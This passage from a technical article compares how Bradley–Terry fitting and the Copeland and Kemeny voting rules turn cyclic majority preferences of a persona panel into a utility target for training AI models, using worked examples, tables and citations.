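|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | A>B>C | 85% for A over C | 40% |
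| A and B | B>C>A | 82% for B over A | 35% |
| B and C | C>A>B | 74% for C over B | 25% |

With more outcomes, the additional comparisons would usually limit such errors, but the choice of pairs would still affect which verdicts the target contradicts.

Reweighting the votes can remove some of this dependence. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site concentrates votes on models of similar quality, then weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection, so that the scores estimate what uniform sampling would have given. In the example with three times as many votes on A against B, giving each of those votes a weight of 1/3 restores the order B>A>C. But the method requires every pair to have some chance of selection, so it can't correct for pairs the developer never queries.

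### Why models that allow cycles are harder to fit

Makhijani and Ugander consider models that give each outcome one or more parameters and use a function f to turn the parameters of two outcomes into a choice probability. They prove that such a model can't produce a cycle if f is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave in the parameters. A developer who prefers a model that can represent cycles to one that removes them therefore has to use an f that isn't log-concave.

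Log-concavity makes the log-likelihood concave, so a program that keeps moving uphill won't get stuck at a local peak below the maximum. The Bradley–Terry model and the equal-variance Thurstonian model both have concave log-likelihoods.

If f(a,b), the probability that an outcome with parameter a beats one with parameter b, is log-concave, the fitted model cannot contain a cycle. In a cycle of three outcomes with parameters a, b and c, f(a,b), f(b,c) and f(c,a) would all be above 1/2. The average of the pairs (a,b), (b,c) and (c,a) is (m,m), where m is the average of a, b and c. Because f is log-concave, f(m,m) is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, so it would also be above 1/2. But an outcome must win exactly half the time against an identical one, so f(m,m) is 1/2 and the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for longer cycles.

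The converse is false, because the Thurstonian model with separate variances can't represent a cycle even though it is not log-concave. The theorem also doesn't cover models with a separate parameter for every pair. Such a model is easy to fit and can record the vote shares, including any cycles, but it needs 69,378 parameters for 373 outcomes and can't predict the result for a pair that no persona has voted on.

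Makhijani and Ugander propose a model that gives each outcome several attributes and picks the winner of a comparison by which outcome wins on most attributes, with noise in each attribute's comparison. With three attributes, the model can match any set of vote shares on a triad, including the 20-persona cycle. This could help a developer predict how the panel will vote, but it doesn't provide a utility target, because each outcome still has three attributes, and combining them into one number per outcome would make the cycle impossible to represent again.

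### What a poor fit reveals

Because a random-utility model can't match a cycle, a developer can look for cycles where the model fits badly. Hamilton and colleagues describe a simple check, the product rule. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the product of the three shares around a triad is the same in both directions. In the 20-persona example, the product is 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.29 in one direction and 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.035 in the other, so no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these shares.

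*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures the failure on each pair as the true log-odds minus the fitted log-odds. The log-odds of a share p are log(p/(1 − p)). In the example, the differences are 0.69 for A over B, 0.76 for B over C and 0.67 for C over A. All three are positive, so the fit understates every majority in the cycle.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) models cycles explicitly by splitting the log-odds into differences between scores and a cyclic part. For three outcomes with equal weights, the split can be calculated by hand. The log-odds of the panel's verdicts are 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, which sum to 2.12. Differences between scores always sum to zero around a triad, so the cyclic part is a third of this total,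 0.71, for each pair. Subtracting it leaves B ahead of A by 0.09 and A ahead of C by 0.30, the same order as in the Bradley–Terry fit. A developer could use the scores as the target and report the cyclic part as what the target leaves out.

As with Singh and Davidov's tests, a poor fit doesn't prove there is a cycle. The earlier 90–90–60 example has no majority cycle, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts its outcomes in the right order, but it misses each share by about 22 points, more than the 17 points in the 20-persona cycle. A close fit doesn't rule out a cycle either. When three 51% majorities form a cycle, the fit gives equal scores and misses each share by only one point. When a triad fits badly, the developer still has to check whether its three majorities form a cycle and whether sampling noise could explain them.

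Average accuracy is an even weaker test. Mazeika and colleagues treat the overall fit of their utility model as a measure of how coherent a model's preferences are. A panel could score well because most pairs are lopsided and easy to predict, yet still have cycles among outcomes with similar utilities. If the developer also chose the pairs adaptively, the votes that would expose a cycle may be missing from both the training and the test data. Holding out random pairs from the votes already collected won't fix this. The developer needs new votes on pairs that complete a triad, including pairs for which the utility model predicts a lopsided vote.

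## What does the Copeland rule do with a cycle?

The Copeland rule ranks outcomes from highest to lowest Copeland score, which is the number of other outcomes that an outcome beats by majority. The size of each majority doesn't matter. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, describe the rule as a special case of Borda's. A developer can compute the score by rounding every vote share to 0 or 1, then adding up each outcome's results as for a Borda score.

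In the 20-persona example, A beats only B, B beats only C and C beats only A. Each outcome scores 1, so the rule returns a three-way tie. A utility target built from these scores neither reverses nor reflects any of the majority verdicts. A model trained towards it would be indifferent between B and C, although 15 of the 20 personas prefer B. The result would be the same if the cycle ran in the opposite direction, or if every majority were 11–9.

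### Tied pairs

The rule is named after A. H. Copeland, who described it in seminar notes at the University of Michigan in 1951, but Llull had proposed nearly the same system in the thirteenth century. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) explain in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* that the two systems differ only in how they score a tied pair. Llull gave both sides a full point, while most researchers give each side half a point and some give neither side any.

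The choice can change the ranking. If two of the seven personas who rank B>C>A switch to B>A>C, A and C tie 10–10, while A still beats B and B still beats C.

| Points for a tie | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B level, then C |
| ½ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A>B>C |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A, then B and C level |

Ties are common in small panels. Mazeika and colleagues' citizen assembly used six personas per pair, and a panel of that size will tie 31% of the time when the population is evenly split on a pair.

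### A fourth outcome

A fourth outcome, D, would lose to A and B but beat C if the 8 personas ranked A>B>D>C, the 7 ranked B>D>C>A and the 5 ranked C>A>B>D. Each persona would still rank A, B and C in the same order as before.

| Outcome | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (13–7), D (13–7) | C (8–12) | 2 |
| B | C (15–5), D (20–0) | A (7–13) | 2 |
| C | A (12–8) | B (5–15), D (5–15) | 1 |
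| D | C (15–5) | A (7–13), B (0–20) | 1 |

The rule now ranks A and B above C and D, but ties A with B and C with D. This ranking matches three of the six majority verdicts, leaves two as ties and reverses one, since it places A above C although C beats A. Before D was added, A and C were tied. As with the Bradley–Terry fit, the order of two outcomes can depend on which others are in the set.

The developer could break these ties using the direct votes. A beats B and D beats C, so the ranking becomes A>B>D>C, which contradicts only one verdict. This doesn't work for the original three-way tie, because the direct votes between the tied outcomes form the cycle.

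If no pair is tied, a cycle means that at least two outcomes have the same score. With n outcomes, the possible scores are the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. If every outcome had a different score, the top one would beat all the others, the next would beat all but the top one, and so on down the list, making a cycle impossible.

Options in a cycle can tie for the highest Copeland score. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with four options and no unique Copeland winner, and proposes choosing between options at random with carefully set probabilities. That is a reasonable way to pick a response, but a utility target still requires a number for each outcome.

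### The top cycle

The top cycle, also called the Smith set, is the smallest group of outcomes whose members all beat every outcome outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. For votes without ties, Contet and colleagues equivalently define the top cycle as the set of outcomes from which a chain of wins leads to every other outcome.

The Copeland rule always ranks every outcome in the top cycle above every outcome outside it. If k of the n outcomes are in the cycle, each member beats all n − k outsiders and therefore scores at least n − k. An outsider loses to every member, so it can score at most n − k − 1, by beating all the other outsiders.

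Removing the top cycle leaves a smaller set with its own top cycle. Repeating this sorts the outcomes into layers, and the same count shows that the rule ranks each layer above the next. The ranking can therefore contain ties or contradict a majority vote only between outcomes in the same layer. If there are no cycles or tied pairs, every layer contains one outcome and the rule returns the majority ranking.

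In the four-outcome example, A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, so all four outcomes are in the top cycle. The Copeland rule places A and B above C and D only because A and B have more wins within that cycle. When all 20 personas rank the fourth outcome first, it scores 3 and forms the top layer alone, while A, B and C score 1 each.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the vote shares doesn't always preserve these layers. If 11 of 20 personas rank A>B>C and the other 9 rank B>C>A, A beats both B and C 11–9, so it is the Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule returns A>B>C, but B has a Borda score of 1.45 against A's 1.10, so the fit puts B first.

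### Fitting a model to majority labels

Xiao and colleagues showed in June 2025 that a Bradley–Terry fit can produce the Copeland order if the developer changes the data. Instead of a vote share, each pair gets a majority label, which is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The fit then minimises

−Σ log P(x over y),

where the sum runs over every pair in which x beats y. They prove that x gets a higher fitted score than y exactly when x has more majority wins.

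The proof uses the same step as the one for the Borda order. At the best fit, an outcome's predicted wins equal its observed wins, which are now its Copeland score w(x). Subtracting y's equation from x's gives

w(x) − w(y) = (e^(s(x)) − e^(s(y))) · K,

where s is the fitted score and K is a sum of positive terms. The two differences must have the same sign, so the fitted scores and the Copeland scores put the outcomes in the same order.

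This only works if every pair has a label and all pairs carry the same weight. Xiao and colleagues assume that there are no ties, or that someone breaks them arbitrarily. Their formula would give a tied pair no weight, but a developer can give it the same weight as the other pairs by assigning half a label to each side. The fit then follows the half-point version of the Copeland rule.

*Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions* credits Stob with a similar result for sport, a 1985 proof that ratings of this kind order players by their number of wins in a round-robin, where everyone plays everyone else once. With majority labels, the outcomes are the players in such a tournament and the panel decides each game.

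Xiao and colleagues also use the result to explain why training on human feedback works well in practice. Developers usually have only one person judge each pair, and a single vote is its own majority, so Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule. But this training follows the majority of the votes collected, which may not be the majority in the population. If a randomly chosen persona votes on each pair, an outcome's expected number of wins is the sum of its vote shares, which is its Borda score. In the panel of 11 and 9, drawing a new persona at random for each pair would put B first 45% of the time and A first 30% of the time, with a three-way tie in the remaining 25%. A developer who wants the panel's Copeland order needs enough votes on each pair to establish the majority before labelling the pair.

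The paper's guarantees also do little to constrain rankings when there is a cycle. Xiao and colleagues prove that the method respects unanimous preferences, puts first any outcome that more than half of the voters rank first, puts any Condorcet winner first, and reproduces the majority ranking if there is one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that any rule trivially meets the last requirement when there is a cycle. None of the four requirements constrains the ranking of the 20-persona panel.

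### When the fitted scores are finite

The proof assumes that a finite best fit exists. This again requires that no group of outcomes wins all its votes against the rest or, equivalently, that a chain of wins leads from every outcome to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits this condition to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957).

Vote shares usually meet this condition, because even a 19–1 vote gives both outcomes some wins. A majority label gives a win to only one of them. If every pair has a label, the scores are finite only when the top cycle contains all the outcomes, and that cycle prevents the scores from matching all the labels.

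In the 20-persona example, the fit to majority labels gives A, B and C equal scores. In the four-outcome example, it scores A and B 1.10 higher than C and D. This predicts that A would beat C with 75% of the vote, but 12 of the 20 personas prefer C.

Without a cycle, the scores diverge. One panel in the previous section has an ordinary majority ranking, in which B beats A 11–9, A beats C 12–8 and B beats C 11–9. Moving the three scores further apart always makes these labels more probable, so there is no best fit. When only some outcomes are in cycles, the gaps between scores are finite within a layer and infinite between layers. This follows from a more general result that Butler and Whelan prove for sports results in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2000).

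Any Condorcet winner therefore has an infinite score, so Xiao and colleagues' proof fails in some cases their guarantees are meant to cover. A penalty on large scores again keeps the fit finite. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions the ridge version, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss. An outcome's wins then equal its predicted wins plus λ times its score. Both terms are larger for the outcome with the higher score, so ranking by score still gives the Copeland order.

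The penalty does determine the size of the gaps. For the panel that ranks B>A>C, the fit gives:

| Penalty λ | Gap between neighbours | Predicted share, B over A | Panel's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 85% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 97% | 55% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% | 55% |

The developer chooses λ, so these gaps don't measure how strongly the panel prefers B to A. Butler and Whelan suggest reporting a more stable number, the share of games a team would be expected to win if it played all the others equally often. If every pair has a majority label, this share is the Copeland score divided by n − 1, which the developer can calculate without fitting a model.

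### When most pairs were never asked

A Copeland score needs a result for every pair, and few large panels have that many votes. The citizen assembly's 12,746 questions compare each outcome with an average of about 68 of the 372 others. An outcome that won all 68 comparisons might still have 68 wins after the developer asked about the rest, while one that lost all 68 might have 304. The developer can't be certain of the order of any two outcomes until they have asked about more than half of those outcomes' pairs.

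Ruling out a candidate as the winner can take fewer votes. In a five-candidate example from Contet and colleagues, six of the ten pairwise results are enough to rule out two candidates, leaving three who could still come first.

Random sampling makes the worst cases unlikely. If the 68 opponents are a random sample and all the labels are correct, an outcome's win rate predicts its full Copeland score with a standard error of about 20 wins near the middle of the ranking. This is enough to separate good outcomes from bad ones, but not close neighbours, and labels based on six votes will add further errors. Adaptive querying makes win rates much less informative, because outcomes near the top and bottom may both win about half of their comparisons against close rivals.

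A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the available labels accounts for the strength of each outcome's opponents, but its ranking can differ from the Copeland order. If the developer leaves out only A against D in the four-outcome example, the model ranks B first, A and D level, and C last. With every pair labelled, A was level with B and above D.

Missing pairs can also create infinite gaps that depend on a single vote. Butler and Whelan describe four teams, a, b, c and d. Teams a and b have beaten each other once, as have c and d, and the only other game is a win for a over c. The best fit gives both a and b a 100% chance of beating either c or d. Similarly, if a set contained one cycle of outcomes about health and another about taxes, and the developer compared the two topics in only one question, the answer would put every outcome in one cycle infinitely far above every outcome in the other.

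### What counting wins leaves out

The Copeland rule counts a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, even when every pair has a label. In a set of 373 outcomes, suppose X beats 200 others with 51% of the vote and loses to 172 with 1%, while Y loses to 200 with 49% and beats 172 with 99%. The rule ranks X above Y because X has more wins, although X's average vote share is 28% and Y's is 72%.

Ignoring the size of majorities is defensible when there is no cycle, because a target can then agree with every majority verdict, and the Copeland rule finds the order that does so, however narrow the votes were. In a cycle, the target has to go against at least one majority, and the size of that majority is the number of personas overruled. In the 20-persona example, ranking A above C overrules 12 personas, while ranking C above B overrules 15. The Copeland scores don't reflect this difference.

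## What does the Kemeny rule do with a cycle?

The Kemeny rule counts the votes that each possible ranking would overrule and returns the ranking with the lowest count. The American mathematician John Kemeny proposed it in 1959. In the 20-persona example, each persona votes on three pairs, which makes 60 votes. There are six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Votes respected | Votes contradicted | Majority verdicts reversed |
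|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | 36 | 24 | C over A |
| B>C>A | 34 | 26 | A over B |
| C>A>B | 30 | 30 | B over C |
| B>A>C | 30 | 30 | A over B, C over A |
| A>C>B | 26 | 34 | B over C, C over A |
| C>B>A | 24 | 36 | A over B, B over C |

The Kemeny ranking is A>B>C. It reverses only C's 12–8 win over A, the narrowest of the three majorities. The Copeland rule leaves all three outcomes tied, and the Bradley–Terry order, B>A>C, contradicts six more votes than the Kemeny ranking does.

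Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, splits the count of contradicted votes into two parts. Any ranking must contradict at least the minority on each pair, which here means 7 + 5 + 8 = 20 votes. Each majority it reverses adds that majority's margin, so A>B>C contradicts 20 + 4 = 24. The first part is the same for every ranking, so the rule selects the ranking whose reversed majorities have the smallest total margin. If the majorities form a ranking, it reverses none of them. In a single cyclic triad, it reverses the majority with the smallest margin.

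Adding D, the fourth outcome from the previous section, gives A>B>D>C. Every cycle among the four includes C's win over A, so reversing that one verdict is still enough to remove them all.

The runner-up in the original example, B>C>A, contradicts only two more votes than A>B>C does. If one persona changed its ranking from C>A>B to C>B>A, the two would tie. When a panel contains only the example's three original rankings, the Kemeny ranking is always that of the largest group, which here has 8 members to the next group's 7. If the developer resamples the 20 personas, A>B>C is the only Kemeny ranking 48% of the time and ties for first another 12%.

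### One true order or real disagreement

Condorcet thought of voting as a way to discover a correct order, and the Kemeny rule has a statistical justification along these lines. Suppose there is a true order and each persona reports it with errors. Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, describe a model in which a ranking becomes exponentially less likely with every pair on which it differs from the true order. If each differing pair multiplies the probability by θ, a number between 0 and 1, the probability of the whole panel's rankings is proportional to

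θ^(number of votes that the true order contradicts).

This is highest when the true order is the Kemeny ranking, whatever the value of θ. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) credits the general result to H. P. Young, who built on Condorcet's model.

The model also gives a probability for each order. In the 20-persona example, the best-fitting θ is 0.72. If all six orders were equally plausible before the vote, A>B>C would have a probability of 54% after it, and B>C>A 28%.

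But the model fits this panel very badly. If the personas were making errors around A>B>C, the most common errors would be B>A>C and A>C>B, which are one swap away. Seven or eight of the 20 personas would be expected to hold one of these two rankings, but none does. Under the model, the chance that all 20 personas hold only the three rankings in the example is about three in a million. Three groups with different preferences are a far better explanation. If that explanation is right, there is no true order for the Kemeny ranking to estimate.

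An underlying order is more plausible when questions have right answers. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six language models rank one another's answers, then combined the rankings with the Kemeny rule and several alternatives. The combined rankings agreed best with human preferences on tasks such as mathematics and less well on creative writing, which a choice between a new hospital and a tax cut more closely resembles. On a general set of questions, the Kemeny rule had the highest average correlation with the human ranking by one measure (0.37, against 0.35 for the next best), but another rule was slightly ahead by a second measure. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between questions.

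A developer can still use the rule without believing in a true order, because overruling as few votes as possible is a reasonable aim in itself. But the rule counts every vote on every pair equally. Gilbert and colleagues report the criticism that a mistake among the best options may matter more than one among the worst.

They also give an example, from Baldiga and Green, of what pairwise votes leave out. Of 100 voters, 49 rank X>Y>Z, 48 rank Z>Y>X and 3 rank Y>Z>X. The Kemeny rule puts Y first because Y narrowly beats both rivals, 51–49 against X and 52–48 against Z, although only three voters like it best. Gilbert and colleagues propose a version of the rule that also counts first choices among three or more options, and this version puts X first. The difference matters for a utility target if the trained model will choose from more than two options at a time.

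### Finding the ranking

Checking every ranking is impossible for a large set, since 373 outcomes can be ranked in about 10^799 ways. The problem can be drawn as a network, with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, weighted by the margin. The developer needs to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes every cycle.

This problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes. Peters proves that it is NP-hard even with three voters, which had been an open question for 25 years. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in July 2026, and Peters simplified it and checked it in the proof language Lean. Together with earlier results, this shows that the problem is NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three upwards. With two voters, either one's ranking is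 a Kemeny ranking.

Cycles make the Kemeny ranking hard to compute. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, splits the margins into a part made of score differences and a cyclic part, much like the split of the log-odds described earlier. When the cyclic part is zero, the Kemeny ranking is the order of the Borda scores, which a computer can find almost instantly.

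Many panels are much easier to solve than the worst case because their cycles are confined to small groups of options. If no pairs are tied, every Kemeny ranking keeps the layers described in the previous section in order, so the developer can solve each layer separately and join the results. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) goes further by proving the order of individual pairs before the main search begins.

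Their method tests whether every ranking that reverses a given majority can be improved. Suppose a ranking of the 20-persona example puts B above A. If C is between them, the ranking is B>C>A, and moving A to the top gains 6 votes against B and loses 4 against C. If C is not between them, swapping A and B gains 6 and loses nothing. So A must be above B in every Kemeny ranking. A similar argument puts B above C, which settles the whole order. In a larger set, each settled pair leaves fewer outcomes that could come between the others, so repeating the test can settle more pairs.

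An integer program handles what remains. For each pair of outcomes x and y, it has a variable equal to 1 if x is ranked above y and 0 otherwise. It minimises the number of votes that the ranking contradicts, under constraints that rule out cycles among any three outcomes. With 373 outcomes, the program has 69,378 variables and about 17 million constraints. Phung and Hamel found that a commercial solver used on its own becomes unreasonably slow at around 100 outcomes.

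They tested the preparatory steps on simulated rankings of 500 outcomes by 10 voters, using the error model above. The table shows how the size of the largest group that must be solved together depends on the voters' accuracy.

| Chance that a voter correctly orders two neighbours in the true order | Pairs settled in advance | Largest group before settling pairs | Largest group after |
|---|---|---|---|
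| 54% | 99.6% | 206 | 30 |
| 53% | 98.9% | 484 | 100 |
| 51% | 95.0% | 500 | 496 |

These steps took a few seconds on a laptop. In the last row, they settled 95% of the pairs but hardly reduced the largest group, so finding an exact solution would still be infeasible. On real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, solving took longer than Phung and Hamel's five-minute limit in only four cases. All four had a group of more than 200 outcomes before the pairs were settled.

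An exact Kemeny ranking of several hundred outcomes is therefore practical if the panel agrees enough to break the set into groups of about 100 or fewer. The simulated voters all shared one underlying order, so the ranking could be harder to compute for a panel with deep disagreements. There may also be more than one exact ranking. In one of Phung and Hamel's examples, four voters rank eight candidates, and several rankings contradict the same minimum of 35 votes.

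When the exact Kemeny ranking is too hard to compute, a developer can use an approximate one and calculate how far it could be from the best. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) shows that if every persona ranks every option, the Copeland order contradicts at most four times as many votes as the Kemeny ranking. If different personas vote on each pair, the limit is nine times.

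These guarantees are too loose to be reassuring, but a tighter one can be calculated from the votes. Every ranking contradicts at least as many votes as the minorities cast, which is 20 in the example. The Bradley–Terry order contradicts 30, so a developer could tell, without knowing the Kemeny ranking, that this order contradicts at most 50% more votes than the Kemeny ranking does. The actual difference is 25%.

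Phung and Hamel also cut large groups into pieces and solve each piece exactly. In simulations with 50 outcomes, one version of this method found an exact Kemeny ranking in 98 of 100 cases with 20 voters, but in only 21 of 100 with five voters.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues take a different approach, which they developed for ranking AI agents. Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each outcome x a rating r(x) and adjusts the ratings step by step to reduce a loss. If the loss were 1 for every vote whose loser is rated above its winner and 0 for every other vote, minimising it would give the Kemeny ranking. But such a loss changes in jumps, so its slope gives no hint about which way to move the ratings. The method replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

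loss for a vote for x over y = 1 / (1 + e^((r(x) − r(y))/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how closely the curve follows the jump. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but a Bradley–Terry fit uses the logarithm of the predicted probability, so the penalty for contradicting a vote has no upper limit, and lopsided votes can dominate the order. Here the penalty is at most 1 per vote, which keeps them from doing so.

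In the 20-persona example, the ratings start equal, and small adjustments first move B above A because B has the higher Borda score. Both also move ahead of C. As C falls further behind, the votes involving it influence the ratings less, until the 13–7 vote for A over B outweighs them. A then overtakes B, and the method ends at the Kemeny ranking.

Lanctot and colleagues prove that the ratings with the lowest loss give a Condorcet winner, if there is one, the highest rating allowed. Raising a Condorcet winner's rating always reduces the loss, because the winner has a majority against every rival. But the theorem allows ties at the top. In the panel of 11 and 9 from the previous section, A is the Condorcet winner, but A and B both get the top rating if ratings must lie between 0 and 1 and τ is 1. With a range of 0 to 100, A is clearly first.

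The theorem also assumes that the method finds the lowest possible loss. The loss can have several local minima, and step-by-step adjustment may stop at one that isn't the lowest. In tests on PrefLib data, the method usually put the Condorcet winner first when there was one, but the rate was 98% with 201 to 500 options and only 56% with more than 500.

Lanctot and colleagues could also calculate the exact Kemeny ranking for 865 real sets of votes with at most ten options. On average, the two rankings differed on between 0 and 4.3% of pairs, depending on the number of options. The highest average, for six options, is less than one of the 15 pairs. These averages include sets of votes without cycles, so they don't show how well the method handles cycles.

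Lanctot and colleagues' Soft Condorcet Optimization doesn't need a vote on every pair, so it would suit a design like Mazeika and colleagues' citizen assembly, where about 82% of pairs have no vote. Lanctot and colleagues compared it with other methods in simulated tournaments among 20 players with known skill. When at least 59% of pairs had never met, it came closest to the true order, whether players faced random opponents or ones of similar skill.

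They also tried to predict the results of games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using records of 52,958 players. Their ranking misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each game, compared with 8.34 for both the Copeland rule and Elo, a rating system based on the Bradley–Terry formula. These tests measure how well a method recovers skill or predicts results, so they don't show how well it works when a missing vote would have completed a cycle.

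### From a ranking to utilities

A Kemeny ranking gives the order of the utilities but not the gaps between them. Neither do the ratings from Soft Condorcet Optimization, which Lanctot and colleagues intend only for sorting. In the 20-persona example, on a scale of 0 to 100, the ratings with the lowest loss are 100 for A, about 50 for B and 0 for C. These ratings would stay the same if every margin doubled.

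The order is enough if the trained model only chooses between guaranteed outcomes and always takes the better one. The gaps also matter if its choices are probabilistic, or if it has to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

One way to get scores that follow the Kemeny order is to fit a Bradley–Terry model with that order as a constraint. In the example, the Kemeny order puts A above B, but the ordinary fit puts B slightly above A. Because the likelihood has a single peak, the best fit that satisfies the constraint gives A and B equal scores. Both are then 0.30 above C's score, and the target no longer distinguishes between A and B. Some outcomes will be tied in this way whenever the two orders disagree. The developer can require a minimum gap between A and B, but the fitted gap will then be exactly that minimum.

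Another option is to fit only the votes on pairs where the ranking agrees with the majority. This is the earlier fit without the vote between A and C. It keeps A above B but predicts a landslide for A over C.

| Source of the gaps | A minus B | B minus C | Predicted share, A over C | Panel's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to all votes, in Kemeny order | 0 | 0.30 | 57.5% | 40% |
| Fit without the reversed pair | 0.62 | 1.10 | 85% | 40% |
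| Equal steps of 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 40% |

The choice of scores affects behaviour. Suppose the model can have B for certain or take a gamble with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C. B has the higher expected utility under the scores in the first row, but the gamble does under those in either of the other rows. The developer can't learn from votes between certain outcomes whether the personas would prefer B or the gamble, so the panel would have to vote on gambles as well.

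### The most agreement a utility function can reach

No other ranking or utility function can match more votes than the Kemeny ranking does, so the maximum in the 20-persona example is 36 of 60, or 60%. Siding with the majority on all three pairs would match 40 votes, but no ranking can do that.

If the developer counts majority labels instead of individual votes, a utility function can match at most two of the three labels in a cyclic triad. A reward model that agrees with 67% of those labels has therefore reached the maximum.

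The Kemeny ranking agrees with the most votes, but not always with the most labels. Suppose the set gains an outcome A′, a slightly worse version of A that every persona ranks just below it. C now beats both A and A′ by 12–8. The Kemeny ranking is A>A′>B>C, which reverses both of these labels, with a total margin of 8. The ranking C>A>A′>B reverses only the label B over C, but that label has a margin of 10. So the Kemeny ranking agrees with four of the six labels, although a utility function could agree with five. To find the most labels a utility function can agree with, the developer must solve the same problem with every margin set to 1.

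That can be just as hard, but there is a quick way to get an upper bound. Every cyclic triad must contain at least one reversed pair. With n outcomes, each pair belongs to n − 2 triads, so reversing one verdict can fix at most n − 2 of them. The total number of triads is the number of pairs times (n − 2)/3. If there are no ties and a fraction c of the triads is cyclic, it follows that

share of labels that a utility function can match ≤ 1 − c/3.

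For a single cyclic triad, c is 1 and the bound is the same two thirds. The bound is 97.1% at the 8.8% rate expected from random rankings in a large panel, and 99.98% at the 0.06% rate found in national elections. The true maximum can be considerably lower, because reversing a pair rarely removes a cycle from every triad that contains it.

The limit applies only to models whose preferences fit a utility function. If a model's choices match more of the labels than any utility function could, its own preferences must contain a cycle. This can happen when developers train the model directly on vote shares.

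## Which rule should set the target, and when does the choice matter?

In the 20-persona example, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B>A>C, the Copeland rule returns a three-way tie, and the Kemeny rule ranks A>B>C.

| Pair | Panel's majority | Bradley–Terry fit | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A (13–7) | B | Tie | A |
| B and C | B (15–5) | B | Tie | B |
| A and C | C (12–8) | A | Tie | A |

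The fitted scores and the Kemeny ranking come from the same 60 votes and differ only on A and B. A model that matches the fitted scores will prefer the tax cut to the hospital, while one that matches the Kemeny ranking will prefer the hospital.

### Which outcomes are in the set

If the developer had left C out, every rule would have put A first, but adding C is enough to make the fit put B above A.

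The Kemeny ranking also depends on which options are in the set. If the developer leaves out B instead, C beats A 12–8 and every rule puts C first, although the Kemeny ranking puts A above C when B is included.

Arrow's theorem makes some dependence of this kind unavoidable, but the Kemeny rule limits it. Removing the first or last outcome of a Kemeny ranking never changes the order of the rest. Putting an outcome first or last contradicts the same votes however the others are ordered, so a better order of the others would have given a better full ranking. The fit lacks this property, since it ranks C last but removing C reverses the order of A and B.

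*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of the problem that is common with generated text, which often includes several near-copies of one option. Suppose the developer adds a second version of one outcome, such as the same tax cut starting a day later. The panel splits 10–10 between the two versions, and each persona treats them alike when comparing them with other outcomes. The two versions share a place in the next table.

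| Outcomes | Bradley–Terry fit | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B>A>C | Three-way tie | A>B>C |
| With a near-copy of A | A, then B and C level | C>A>B | A>B>C |
| With a near-copy of B | A>B>C | A>B>C | A>B>C |
| With a near-copy of C | B>A>C | B>C>A | B>C>A |

One extra wetland changes the Kemeny ranking because C's win over A now counts twice, for a combined margin of 8. The ranking therefore reverses A's win over B, which has a margin of 6. An extra hospital gives C a second majority win, which puts C first under the Copeland rule. Any of the three outcomes can therefore come first, depending on the rule and on which outcome the developer happened to write twice.

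Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for the Bradley–Terry fit that weights each outcome by how much of the space of possible outcomes lies closest to it. Near-copies then share the weight that one version would have had. In the example, giving B and its copy half the usual weight each restores the original scores exactly. But the developer must first choose a measure of similarity, and that choice affects the target.

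### The case for following majorities

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge rules by two requirements. Pareto optimality requires x to score higher than y if every voter prefers x to y. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majorities' ranking if the majorities form one. They argue that when people disagree because they hold different values, there is no correct ranking to estimate, so requirements like these are a better guide than statistical accuracy.

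If every outcome has its own score and every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit meets the first requirement but can violate the second, as in the panel of 11 and 9 from the Copeland section. The Copeland and Kemeny rules meet both requirements.

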